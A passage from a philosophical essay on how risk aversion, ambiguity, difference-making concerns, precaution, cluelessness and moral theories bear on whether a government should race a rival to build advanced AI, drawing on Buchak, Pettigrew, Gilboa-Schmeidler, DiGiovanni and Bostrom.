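Risk weighting also cannot change the answer for someone who thinks the rival's world is equally likely to be worthless or as good as the preferred one. Racing still makes the better result more likely, and R always rises with probability.

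### When the rival's victory is the worst outcome

Some supporters of racing think that living under the rival would be worse than extinction. Suppose v is −1. Catastrophe is then the middle outcome, and the score is

−1 + R(chance of avoiding a rival victory) + R(chance of the best)

Racing raises the chance of avoiding a rival victory from 55% to 74.5% and the chance of the best outcome from 45% to 59.5%. Because both chances rise, racing is better than restraint at every level of risk aversion. With x² as the risk function, racing scores −0.091 and restraint scores −0.495.

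The same holds for every negative v. Supporters of restraint cannot persuade such a chooser by appealing to caution. They have to argue that the rival's world would be better than extinction, or that the probabilities are wrong. For an extremely cautious chooser, a small change in v can reverse the choice if it changes v's sign. With an exponent of 10, restraint is better at v = 0.05 and racing is better at v = −0.05.

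Uncertainty about v can also make risk aversion a reason to race. Suppose a rival victory has a 99% chance of producing a world worth 0.95 and a 1% chance of producing one worth −15. Its average value is about 0.79, so maximising expected value favours restraint. But the worst possible outcome is now a terrible rival regime, which racing makes less likely, so racing is better once the exponent passes about 4. In the earlier case, where a rival world was certainly worth 0.5, an exponent of 4 favoured restraint. Advice to be cautious is therefore not much help until people agree on which outcome is worst.

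### Maximin and the chance of the worst

Maximin compares options only by their worst case, so it ranks racing and restraint equally whatever the sign of v. It would still rank them equally if restraint carried a 1% chance of catastrophe and racing a 90% chance, which makes it a poor guide to deciding how much danger to accept.

Maximin is also more extreme than Pettigrew's version of risk-weighted expected utility. To match maximin, R would have to be 0 for every probability below 1, so that only a guaranteed improvement counted. Pettigrew requires R to rise continuously, so a higher chance of avoiding the worst outcome always gets some weight.

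Another rule is to minimize the chance of the worst outcome. If v is positive, the worst outcome is catastrophe, and the rule favours restraint because it carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, compared with 15% for racing. If v is negative, the worst outcome is a rival victory, and the rule favours racing because it carries a 25.5% chance of that, compared with 45% for restraint. Risk-weighted scores eventually favour the same options as the exponent grows, because the chance of the worst outcome comes to outweigh everything else.

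However, the rule ignores every other consideration. Suppose v is 0.1, and racing would guarantee the preferred side's victory if no catastrophe occurred but add a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. The rule would still require restraint. What the rule requires also depends on how finely people divide the outcomes. Suppose some AI takeovers would kill everyone painlessly and others would keep people alive in agony. If these count as separate outcomes, only the second is the worst, and the rule would permit any increase in the risk of extinction as long as it made the agony slightly less likely.

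### Can caution favour extinction?

Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, used Buchak's theory to argue that longtermists who allow for risk aversion may have to favor hastening human extinction, given how they value the future. Longtermists think that influencing the far future is among the most important things we can do, and they usually want to prevent extinction.

He considers four futures. One unit of value is a year of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure. The two extreme futures each contain ten billion people at a time for a billion years.

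| Future | Value | Probability without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to one of two imaginary charities or do nothing. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. The Happy Future Fund is easily the best choice by expected value, because a donation to it adds about a billion units.

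If R(x) = xᵏ and k is above 1.5, the order reverses. The Quiet End Foundation ranks first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. Pettigrew calls this level of risk aversion moderate.

The reversal comes from what R does to very small probabilities. An exponent of 1.5 lowers the weight on the long happy future from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, and raises the weight on the long miserable future from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future then gets nearly five times as much weight as the happy one, even though the happy one is a hundred times more likely. On these numbers, the ranking of the two charities reverses at an exponent of about 1.4.

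Pettigrew tested how much his result depended on the inputs. It held for any initial probability of extinction, and for larger and smaller effects of the donation. It was weaker if the happy future also contained great art, science and other achievements that add value beyond pleasure. At an exponent of 1.5, the result held only if these achievements multiplied the value of that future by no more than about 2.5, but at 1.6 it held even for a factor of 8. The result also became fragile at 1.5 if both charities spent some of their money on making any surviving future better.

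The probability of the miserable future matters even more. If it were 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10 million, the extra chance of a mediocre future would outweigh it, and the Happy Future Fund would be better at any exponent below about 200. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between those two figures.

The running example leads to the same uncomfortable conclusion if v is −1. Certain, painless extinction would score 0. With the risk function x², racing scores −0.091, so it beats restraint but loses to certain extinction. That is true at any exponent above about 1.75. A supporter of racing who relies on both a v of −1 and moderate risk aversion therefore has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't favour ending humanity on purpose. Many people would take this as proof that one of the two assumptions is wrong. Pettigrew expects most readers to see his own conclusion as a reason to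 reject the moral assumptions behind it, and says he is agnostic.

### Reducing the danger directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even a very cautious person should not work towards extinction, because there are better ways to make a miserable future less likely, such as working against permanent totalitarianism, war, poverty and factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to replace some chance of a long miserable future with the same chance of a happy or middling future than with the same chance of extinction.

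This reply applies equally to racing. Suppose v is −1 and another measure, such as protecting AI models from theft, could cut the rival's overall chance of winning to 25.5% without adding to the risk of catastrophe. The preferred side would then win 64.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% under racing, and the risk of catastrophe would stay at 10%. Anyone should prefer this to racing, whether they are risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. Fear of a terrible rival regime therefore supports racing only if no safer measure would reduce the rival's chance of winning enough.

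A deal possible only with restraint could also make the rival's victory less terrible. A chooser who maximized expected value would prefer restraint once the deal raised v from −1 to about −0.24. For a more cautious chooser using x², raising v to −0.42 would be enough, because the worst outcome counts for more.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could cause human extinction without making misery more likely. Voluntary extinction is implausible because people want children. Even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement expects it to fail, since everyone would have to comply. The remaining methods include nuclear war, engineered diseases and runaway climate change, any of which could leave survivors in a worse world.

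Their list of methods also includes speeding up the development of advanced AI. They point out that AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone, and that this could raise the risk of a miserable future. Racing might also raise that risk. In the running example, every catastrophe has a value of 0, but if some AI takeovers would be worse than the rival's victory, racing would no longer be better for every cautious chooser with a negative v.

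Another of their cases shows a strange feature of the theory. Two planets share the same fate, with a 70% chance of utopia and a 30% chance of dystopia. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for technology that has a 50% chance of letting it reach the other planet and prevent a civilization from arising there. If utopia is worth 100, dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0, then with the function x², letting civilization develop on both planets scores −4. Ending both scores 0, so it would be best to prevent civilization on the second planet too. Yet waiting for the chance to do so scores −15.5, while ending humanity now scores −2, so the theory favors ending humanity now.

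Waiting adds a middle outcome, in which both planets are extinct, and halves the chance of both the best and the worst. Because of how R weights outcomes by rank, this reduces the weight on the best outcome much more than the weight on the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this result is reason enough to reject risk-weighted expected utility. The result does make it harder to treat the theory as a simple expression of the wish to avoid disaster.

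### Whose attitude to risk should count?

A president who is willing to take risks may have no right to take them with everyone else's lives. Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) proposes a Risk Principle for choices made on another person's behalf. The decision-maker should use that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". "Within reason" excludes attitudes that are too extreme to be reasonable, even if they are rational.

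This principle would settle the running example only if people agreed on how much caution is reasonable. At v = 0.5, it would permit racing if the most cautious reasonable exponent were 2, but not if it were 4. Buchak's formulation does not specify the most cautious reasonable exponent.

Pettigrew supports a weaker version with a case in which eight mountaineers are roped together below a treacherous section, where a fall by the leader would badly injure them all. They agree about how good it would be to reach the summit, how bad an injury would be, and how likely each is. But three are cautious and want to go down, while the other five would go on. The leader knows this but has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, even though most of the group would go on.

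He proposes combining the attitudes to risk of everyone affected and giving extra weight to the cautious ones, but only where the choice could cause harm. A traveller may book an unpredictable holiday for a cautious friend if even the worst outcome would be a good time. The extra weight does not give the most cautious person a veto. A government may build nuclear power stations even though someone could reasonably fear nuclear power so much that they would reject it whatever its benefits. He also thinks a one-in-a-million chance that somebody would refuse a risk is not enough to rule that risk out.

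One method he suggests is a weighted average of people's risk functions. If eight citizens face the running example at v = 0.5, five of them risk-neutral and three with an exponent of 5, racing is better when everyone's attitude counts equally. Restraint becomes narrowly better if each cautious citizen counts twice. The extra weight for cautious people can therefore change which option is better, and Pettigrew does not specify how large it should be.

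He notes that experiments suggest most people are fairly risk-averse, so his principle would push even a bold decision-maker towards caution. But the hikers agreed about what was worth reaching, whereas the people exposed to an AI catastrophe include the rival's citizens, many of whom may want the rival to win. If those citizens value their side's victory at 1 and the other side's at 0.5, racing lowers their chance of the best outcome from 45% to 25.5% and also lowers their chance of avoiding catastrophe, so no attitude to risk could make racing acceptable to them.

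Even on the preferred side, a government would have to ask citizens whether they want to win, how much extra danger they would accept for a given improvement in the odds, and how bad they think defeat would be. Someone might reject racing because they are cautious or because they don't much mind if the rival wins, and only the first reason reflects their attitude to risk.

In a conference talk in July, Buchak (2026) argued that taking a risk for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people. On this approach, someone deciding whether to race has to ask who would bear the harms as well as how likely they are.

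### Consent and future people

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question whether other people's attitudes to risk should count. If an attitude to risk is just a person's judgement about how to pursue their own goals, it is unclear why anyone else should follow it when protecting that person's interests. They allow a possible exception for legal proxies and elected representatives. A president might therefore have to take account of voters' caution, but the head of an AI company would not.

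The alternative is that these attitudes reflect what is good for people. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh challenge this with a puzzle about two people, Ann and Bob. Both prefer a small benefit for certain to a gamble with a 1% chance of a large benefit, a 1% chance of nothing and a 98% chance of the small one. Both also prefer a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. Risk-weighted expected utility permits this combination. With the function x², it arises whenever the large benefit is worth between 4 and 200 times as much as the small one.

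One policy gives Ann the certain small benefit and Bob the 1% chance of the large one. Another gives Ann the gamble and Bob the 2% chance of the small benefit. Both of them prefer the first policy. But the benefits can be arranged so that, under either policy, there is a 1% chance that one person gets the small benefit and the other the large one, and a 99% chance that one gets the small benefit and the other nothing. The policies then differ only in who gets what, so an impartial policymaker should be indifferent between them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that people's attitudes to risk probably don't reflect their best interests.

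Jacob Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) that Buchak's way of moving from individual caution to principles for a whole society leads to choices that everyone would reject, and to choices that guarantee a worse distribution.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suspect that most people want the hikers' leader to turn back because going on would expose her companions to serious harm without their consent. This explanation also fits cases where Pettigrew's principle looks too strict. For example, a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is.

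Nobody has asked the world's population to consent to an AI race. But consent alone does not decide between the two options, because people have not consented to living under the rival either. If only catastrophe counts as a serious harm, restraint exposes them to a 10% chance and racing to 15%. If a rival victory counts as well, the figures are 55% and 40.5%. (Some moral theories treat imposing a risk as worse than failing to prevent one, which would strengthen the case for restraint.)

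Future people create another difficulty, because today's decisions affect who will exist and what they will be like. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfied life, but would grow up loving risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have chosen the other option, since the cautious child's attitude favors the safe life and the risk-loving child's favors the gamble.

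The winner of an AI race could have the same effect on a much larger scale, by shaping the culture and education of everyone born afterwards. Judging each option only by the attitudes to risk of the people it would produce does not solve the problem, because it would imply that parents whose children face an uncertain life should move to a slightly worse neighbourhood if growing up there made the children fond of risk. It would also let a government justify a dangerous race by planning to raise a reckless population.

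In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), an earlier version of his argument, Pettigrew considered whether people in a long, happy future might lose their caution because they no longer faced scarcity. He replied that they would be the lucky ones. The people who suffered if things went badly would probably still be risk-averse, and he thought their attitudes deserved even more weight. That answer is plausible for a miserable future under a tyrant, but it is less helpful for extinction, which would mostly harm people alive now, whom we can ask about their attitudes to risk.

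### Should outcomes that racing cannot change matter?

The main traditional objection to rules like Buchak's is that they violate the *sure-thing principle*. According to this principle, if two options have the same result in some circumstances, that result should make no difference to which option is better. Ann and Bob's preferences violate it. In each of their two choices, what they pick matters only with 2% probability, when they get either the small benefit for certain or an even chance of the large benefit or nothing. In the other 98%, they get the same result whichever option they pick, which is the small benefit in the first choice and nothing in the second. Changing that shared result reverses their preference.

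The running example can produce the same reversal. With v = 0.5 and an exponent of 4, restraint is better than racing, by 0.349 to 0.324. Adding a 50% chance that AI progress stalls reverses the ranking, if a stall means the world turns out as well as it would have under the preferred side, whether or not anyone raced. Racing then scores 0.568 and restraint 0.545. Yet it seems obvious that restraint should still be better overall, since the choice makes no difference if progress stalls and restraint is better if it continues.

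The possible stall raises the chance of the best outcome to 72.5% under restraint and almost 80% under racing. The scale is steeper in that range, so the improvement from racing counts for more than before. This chooser would race while uncertain but switch to restraint after learning that progress would continue. They might even prefer not to find out. According to Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, Buchak defends avoiding free information in some cases, arguing that it may mislead. That defence fails here if the news about AI progress is completely reliable.

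Another objection is that a cautious person can make a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another. Suppose Sheila must also choose between a second pair of reserves, where one again guarantees 49 new species and the other offers 100 only if the migration *has* started. Choosing the safe reserve both times gives her 98 species, while choosing the risky one both times gives her 100, because exactly one of the two gambles must succeed. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both choices in advance, she will plan for them together and take the two risky trips. If she doesn't know, her mistake is no more troubling than the mistakes expected-value maximizers make when they learn something new between two bets. Governments that deal with AI policy one decision at a time may often lack this advance knowledge.

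Buchak's basic answer to the sure-thing objection is that a rational person may care about an option as a whole. A risk-averse person cares more about securing a good worst case than a good best case, and how much an improvement helps with that depends on what else might happen. Ann has a reason to treat the two choices differently because a guaranteed small benefit protects her from ending up with nothing, while a 2% chance of it offers hardly any protection.

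Pettigrew himself was once a critic of Buchak's theory. He and Rachael Briggs each argued that only people who maximize expected utility are rational. Buchak replies that their arguments fail, but acknowledges that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory. Briggs had objected that people who follow it lose a valuable way to simplify decisions. People who maximize expected utility can ignore everything that their choice won't affect. A risk-averse government deciding whether to race may also have to estimate how likely AI progress is to stall, and how good the world would be if it did, even if racing would change neither.

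## What if the probabilities are guesses?

Nobody knows how likely AI progress is to stall, and most of the other probabilities in the running example are guesses too. Unlike someone betting on a coin toss, who knows the odds, someone deciding whether to race may be unable to tell whether racing adds 1 percentage point of risk or 10. They might reasonably hesitate to pick a number in the middle.

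### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg published the classic illustration in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second holds 100 balls, all red or black, in unknown proportions. You pick an urn and a colour, and you win $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn.

No single probability can explain this. If you would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second, you seem to think the second contains fewer than 50 red balls. But then you should also think it contains more than 50 black ones, and want to bet on black from it.

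*Ambiguity aversion* is the preference for options whose probabilities are known. Laura Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*, distinguishes it from two other kinds of caution: wanting to avoid the worst states of the world, and not wanting one's own actions to do harm or achieve nothing. A person can have one without the others. For example, someone who happily bets on coin tosses may still refuse to bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn whose mix of colors is unknown.

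Economists disagree about whether the refusal is rational. Nehring, of the University of California, Davis, agrees with earlier critics that theories of ambiguity aversion have not shown that it is rational. He thinks a rational person in this position looks for robust choices, and that ambiguity aversion is only a "semi-rational" substitute.

### The lowest expected value

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, gave ambiguity aversion its standard formal rule. The chooser starts with a set of probabilities instead of a single one, calculates each option's expected value under every member of the set, and ranks the options by their lowest results. If the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour is worth at least $30. A bet on the first urn is worth $50, so it wins. (Maximin, by contrast, ignores probabilities.)

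Suppose that in the running example e could be anywhere from 1 to 10 points and d anywhere from 5 to 30, and the probabilities under restraint stay the same. The table gives the range of expected values, first with v fixed at 0.5 and then with v anywhere from −1 to 0.9.

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint, v = 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Racing, v = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.801 |
| Restraint, v from −1 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.855 |
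| Racing, v from −1 to 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.872 |

With v fixed at 0.5, the rule favours restraint. Racing does worst when it adds 10 points of risk and only 5 points to the chance of winning, which gives an expected value of 0.80 × 0.775 = 0.62. But racing has the higher expected value for about four-fifths of the possible combinations of e and d. Someone who treated every combination as equally likely would value racing at about 0.71 and would therefore choose to race.

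When v can vary, the rule favours racing, because both options now do worst at v = −1 and racing makes that outcome less likely. The upper limit of 0.9 has no effect; the verdict depends only on how low v might go, and changes at about −0.11. The choice therefore turns on which bad possibilities the chooser includes in the set. The rule favours restraint for someone who worries about accidents and considers the rival merely mediocre, but racing if they also take seriously the possibility of a rival worse than extinction.

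The same applies to the probabilities under restraint, which the table treats as known. Many supporters of racing would say that slowing down is the more uncertain option. Suppose the preferred side's chance of winning might be as low as 20% under restraint but is at least 55% under racing. At v = 0.5, restraint's lowest expected value falls to 0.54, below racing's 0.62. Restraint's lowest expected value is below racing's whenever the preferred side's chance under restraint might be less than about 38%.

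### Can the rule cover doubts about value?

Letting v vary goes beyond Gilboa and Schmeidler's proposal, in which the chooser is unsure about probabilities but has settled values. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper on the same model, likewise combines a set of probabilities with "a single utility index".

Some doubts about v are doubts about facts, though, and the original rule can handle those. Suppose the rival would create either a decent world worth 0.9 or a monstrous one worth −1, and nobody knows how likely each is. The two values are fixed, so v, their average weighted by probability, depends only on the chance of the monstrous world. It can be as low as −1 only if the chooser thinks that world might be certain. If they put its chance at 20% at most, v can't fall below 0.52, and the rule favours restraint. The rule favours racing only if that chance might exceed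 about 53%, which is a much stronger claim than that the rival could turn out to be monstrous.

Other doubts about v come from moral uncertainty. Even if the chooser knew exactly what the rival would do, they could be unsure how bad such a regime would be.

Ambiguity aversion can also be a reason to diversify. Someone who bets half their stake on red and half on black from the second urn is sure to win half the prize. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that donors can have a similar reason to divide their money between organisations. In the cases in the table, a compromise between racing and restraint would not help, because its lowest expected value would lie between theirs. A government would do better to fund measures that fail in different circumstances, such as safety research, which would help if e is high, and protection against the theft of AI models,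 which would help if the rival is dangerous.

### Not wanting to be the one who makes things worse

A president might accept that racing is a good gamble for the world and still dread being the person who ended the world. This is *difference-making risk aversion*, which concerns the change one's own act makes. To measure that change, the president needs a default to compare against.

With restraint as the default and v at 0.5, racing turns a rival victory into a victory for the preferred side in 14.5 futures out of 100, a gain of 0.5 in each. In another 5, it turns a rival victory into catastrophe, a loss of 0.5 in each. If the president gives harm three times as much weight as benefit, racing scores 0.0725 − 3 × 0.025 = −0.0025, so the president holds back.

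If racing is the default instead, restraint would prevent the 5 catastrophes but give up the 14.5 victories, so it scores 0.025 − 3 × 0.0725 = −0.1925. The same president, with the same values and probabilities, would therefore keep racing.

There is no neutral way to choose between these defaults. A slowdown looks like the intervention because the companies are already competing. But training a dangerous system is also an action, and declining to train it looks more like inaction.

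Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, have a deeper objection. True benevolence, they argue, is a desire that the world be better, and wanting to make a difference oneself can conflict with it. In a talk about the paper, Greaves accepted that it is harmless, and often useful, to focus on what one can control. The trouble comes from adding risk aversion, because people may then reject an option that gives the world better odds at every level. (The technical name for this is a violation of stochastic dominance.)

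For example, the calculation above assumed that racing leaves the result unchanged in about 80% of futures. But small changes can have large effects, and a hurried project would involve different people, decisions and accidents. If the outcomes with and without racing were independent, racing would leave the world worse off than not racing would about 25% of the time, compared with 5% before. The president would then refuse to race if harm counted just 1.3 times as much as benefit.

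Suppose a safety measure raises the preferred side's chance of victory from 45% to 46% and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Nobody who valued the three outcomes this way and cared only about how the world turns out could object to it. But if the measure reshuffles history in the same way, a president who gives harm 1.1 times the weight of benefit will reject it, because it will often, by chance, replace a good outcome with a bad one.

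Greaves and colleagues also show that these preferences can be collectively self-defeating. Suppose two companies can each adopt a different safety technique, and exactly one works, though nobody knows which. The one that works does 3 units of good and the other does 2 units of harm. If both adopt their techniques, the world certainly gains 1 unit. But if each company counts the harm it does double, each sees an even chance of +3 or −4 from its own technique, so both refuse.

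*Better difference-making views*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests several repairs. One is to compare the best results of one option with the best results of the other, and so on down to the worst, which removes the effect of reshuffling. In the race, this comparison raises the weight on harm at which the president refuses from 1.3 back to 2.9. Another repair is to stop giving inaction a special status, perhaps by treating each option as the default in turn. With only two options and this simple way of weighting harm, the option with the higher expected value then always gets the better score, so the caution disappears. Someone who opposes racing because they don't want to make things worse therefore has to defend treating restraint as the default.

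### Does the precautionary principle apply?

The precautionary principle is, roughly, that uncertainty about a serious threat is no excuse for failing to guard against it. It appeals partly because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes, people have often ignored early warnings and suffered avoidable damage. Critics doubt that the phrase names a single coherent principle, and the cruder versions are easy to ridicule because a precaution can also lead to disaster.

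In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version for possible catastrophes. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, discuss it under the name he gave it, the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. It borrows from John Rawls the idea that choosing the option with the best worst case is reasonable in special circumstances:

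- The chooser has no reliable information about the probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser cannot accept.
- The threats are realistic.

The race meets some of these conditions. Nobody has reliable figures for e or d. Catastrophe is also a realistic threat, and according to Hopster, realism is the one requirement that everyone who works on the principle seems to accept. But permanent tyranny under the rival is not far-fetched either, so this condition gives no reason to dismiss the main fear behind racing.

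The main obstacle is that restraint can also end in catastrophe, so its guaranteed minimum is no better than that of racing. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition, similarly finds that the worst cases of pausing AI and continuing are tied, because someone might build and use a misaligned system either way.

Gardiner's principle would support a stronger kind of restraint. Suppose a verified worldwide pause could bring the risk of catastrophe close to zero, and the rival's world would be worth 0.9. The pause would then guarantee a good minimum, a better winner would add little to it, and racing would endanger it. If the rival's world were worth only 0.3, a better winner could add much more, so the principle would not apply. The principle could even support racing if a large lead made the preferred side safe and the rival's victory were the unacceptable outcome.

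### Might the evidence support neither option?

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule nearly always ranks one option above another. A stricter rule does so only if the first option does at least as well as the second under every probability in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice made by the stricter rule "objectively rational" and a choice based on the lowest expected value "subjectively rational".

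With the ranges above for e and d, the stricter rule favours racing if v is below about −0.11 and restraint if v is above about 0.96. It favours neither between those values, where nearly every view of the rival that people defend falls. At v = 0.5, racing could be better than restraint by 0.126 or worse by 0.055.

Philosophers use *cluelessness* for the worry that we are in this position about almost everything, because we know so little about the long-run effects of our actions. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) combined that worry with the maximality rule, which permits any option unless some alternative is better under every probability one takes seriously. Indirect effects matter overwhelmingly and are very hard to foresee, so the rule seems to permit far more than effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can with their time and money) usually suppose. He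 concluded that no compelling decision theory takes a longtermist view, fully accounts for how uncertain we are and still supports effective altruists' usual priorities.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) gives the most developed recent argument, which has three premises. First, to prefer one action to another for the sake of everyone's good, we need grounds for expecting that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give the preferred action a higher expected value. Second, we have no such grounds if our picture of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our picture is too coarse for any pair of actions, partly because many of the possible consequences have never occurred to us.

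*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) applies its argument to AI control, which means preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. It considers futures in which rogue AIs, benevolent humans or malevolent humans lock in their values, plus a catch-all for everything else. Suppose control work lowers the chance of a rogue AI future by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a benevolent human one by 1 point, with small changes elsewhere. If the rogue AI future is worth 0.7 and the benevolent human future is worth 2, the work is worth +0.0058. If the benevolent human future is worth only 0.2, the work is worth −0.0122. DiGiovanni admits that he made up the numbers, and says this is the point, because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges.

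DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and therefore cancel out, because each discovery should change our view of what else we may have missed, and we don't know how. For example, someone who assumed that an American slowdown would simply give China the lead would have to reconsider after reading ChinaTalk's analysis of how much Chinese laboratories learn from American models, and might wonder what other assumptions are wrong.

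Even if he is right, his conclusion applies only to reasons that come from the impartial good. Honesty, compassion and other moral norms can still guide people. A president could therefore be clueless about what is best for the universe and still have a duty not to gamble with citizens' lives.

### Using one's best judgement

In 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. According to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, the competition drew 76 essays, but the judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds.

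One of the winners, Magnus Vinding, objected that a single dissenting probability should not turn a clear preference into no preference. He proposed measuring how strongly the estimates favour an option. One of his formulas divides the gap between the midpoints of the two ranges of expected value by the sum of their half-widths. A score of 1 means the ranges just touch. In the running example at v = 0.5, racing is ahead by 0.39. If v may lie anywhere from −1 to 0.9, its lead falls to 0.06.

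A judge replied that the edges of these ranges are hopelessly fuzzy in practice. This is a problem for the race because nobody can rule out that e could be as high as 15 points instead of 10, and that change lowers the 0.39 to 0.15.

The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), rejects the argument more directly. Questions about the far future are often extremely difficult, but he thinks that claiming nobody could reach a reasonable view, however carefully they investigated, goes much further. The evidence may support one precise probability better than others even if we have no procedure for finding it. He is also more confident that we should expect a nuclear war to be bad for the world than that all three of DiGiovanni's premises are true. He suggests, as a starting point, that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to turn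 out well in the long run.

A commenter asked why anyone should trust Chappell over an "Anti-Richard" who judges that nuclear war would be good on balance, perhaps because the survivors would be more careful. The commenter argued that evolution has weeded out people with bad judgement about jumping off cliffs, but that nothing similar has tested our judgement about the next billion years. Chappell answered that a sceptic can ask the same question about any belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past, and that at some point we have to decide which claims are more credible.

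Chappell's reply is persuasive about nuclear war, where the effects we can foresee are overwhelmingly bad. It helps less with the race, because extinction and permanent tyranny are both terrible, and racing raises the risk of extinction to reduce the risk of tyranny. Chappell says that expected value is a judgement call when the considerations we can see conflict and we are unsure how to weigh them.

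## How do moral theories rank the outcomes?

Better evidence about the probabilities would not settle how extinction compares with tyranny, because one moral theory may rank outcomes by the number of happy lives and another by the number of rights violations.

Any theory that puts a value on all three outcomes implies a v:

v = (rival's victory − catastrophe) / (preferred side's victory − catastrophe)

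With the running example's probabilities, racing is better if this is below 0.74, as long as the theory ranks the preferred side's victory above catastrophe. Some theories don't rank it that way, and others restrict what the chooser may do to people, however they value the outcomes.

### Counting every future life

Total utilitarians give a happy life in a distant galaxy the same weight as one on Earth today. If space could hold anything like the populations Bostrom calculated in 2003, nearly all the well-being at stake depends on how the winner uses the resources there, and very little on how the winner treats the eight billion people now alive.

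For a total utilitarian, v is the well-being the rival would create as a fraction of what the preferred side would create. If the preferred side would turn half its resources into happy lives and the rival 40%, v is 0.8 and restraint is better. If the rival would turn only 30%, v is 0.6 and racing is better. Elections and free speech matter only if they change those percentages, and it isn't obvious how much they would. For example, a democracy might leave most of space as a nature reserve, while a one-party state might fill it with contented citizens.

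The treatment of digital minds could matter more than the treatment of dissidents, because there may be far more digital minds. In *Discussion Thread*, a 2025 debate on the EA Forum about whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures in which we survive, one participant warned that the future could be very bad if we treat digital minds as we now treat livestock. A total utilitarian can infer little from the present rivalry between America and China about which of them would treat digital minds better.

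Another participant pointed out that people can value future happy lives without adding them up, for example by caring about the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. Suppose lives so far have averaged 4 on some scale, future lives would average 8 if the preferred side won and 6 if the rival did, and future people would far outnumber past ones. Extinction would leave the average at 4, so v is (6 − 4) / (8 − 4), or 0.5, and racing is better. If lives under the rival would average 3, v is −0.25, and an average utilitarian would prefer extinction to the rival winning, even if a life at 3 is well worth living.

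### What people alive now stand to gain

A strict person-affecting view counts only people who already exist, some of whom would die as a result of either catastrophe or delay. Bostrom works out what this implies in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, new medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

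(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below about 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Those limits come from comparing an immediate launch with never building superintelligence at all. In a richer model, people can wait while research makes it safer. If m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence (2.5%), m₁ the rate afterwards (0.07%), and r the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls, the best time to launch is when that risk has dropped to

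(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this is about 19%, and the best wait starting from a 50% risk is about nine years. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is only about four years, because the risk becomes low enough sooner. It is zero if research cuts the risk by just 1% a year, because waiting achieves so little.

Both the 10% and the 15% in the running example are below 19%. If either winner would share the medicine and treat people equally well, v is 1, and the case for restraint depends on how long restraint would delay the launch. With Bostrom's death rates, the 5-point gain in safety justifies a delay of up to about 2.4 years. His 2003 argument, which counted future people, would justify a delay of 50 million years for the same gain.

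Impatience can lengthen or shorten the acceptable delay of 2.4 years. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the delay rises to 2.9 years, because the distant centuries they would gain count for less. But if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, discounting shortens the acceptable delay from 2.3 years to 1.5, because impatient people want the better life soon.

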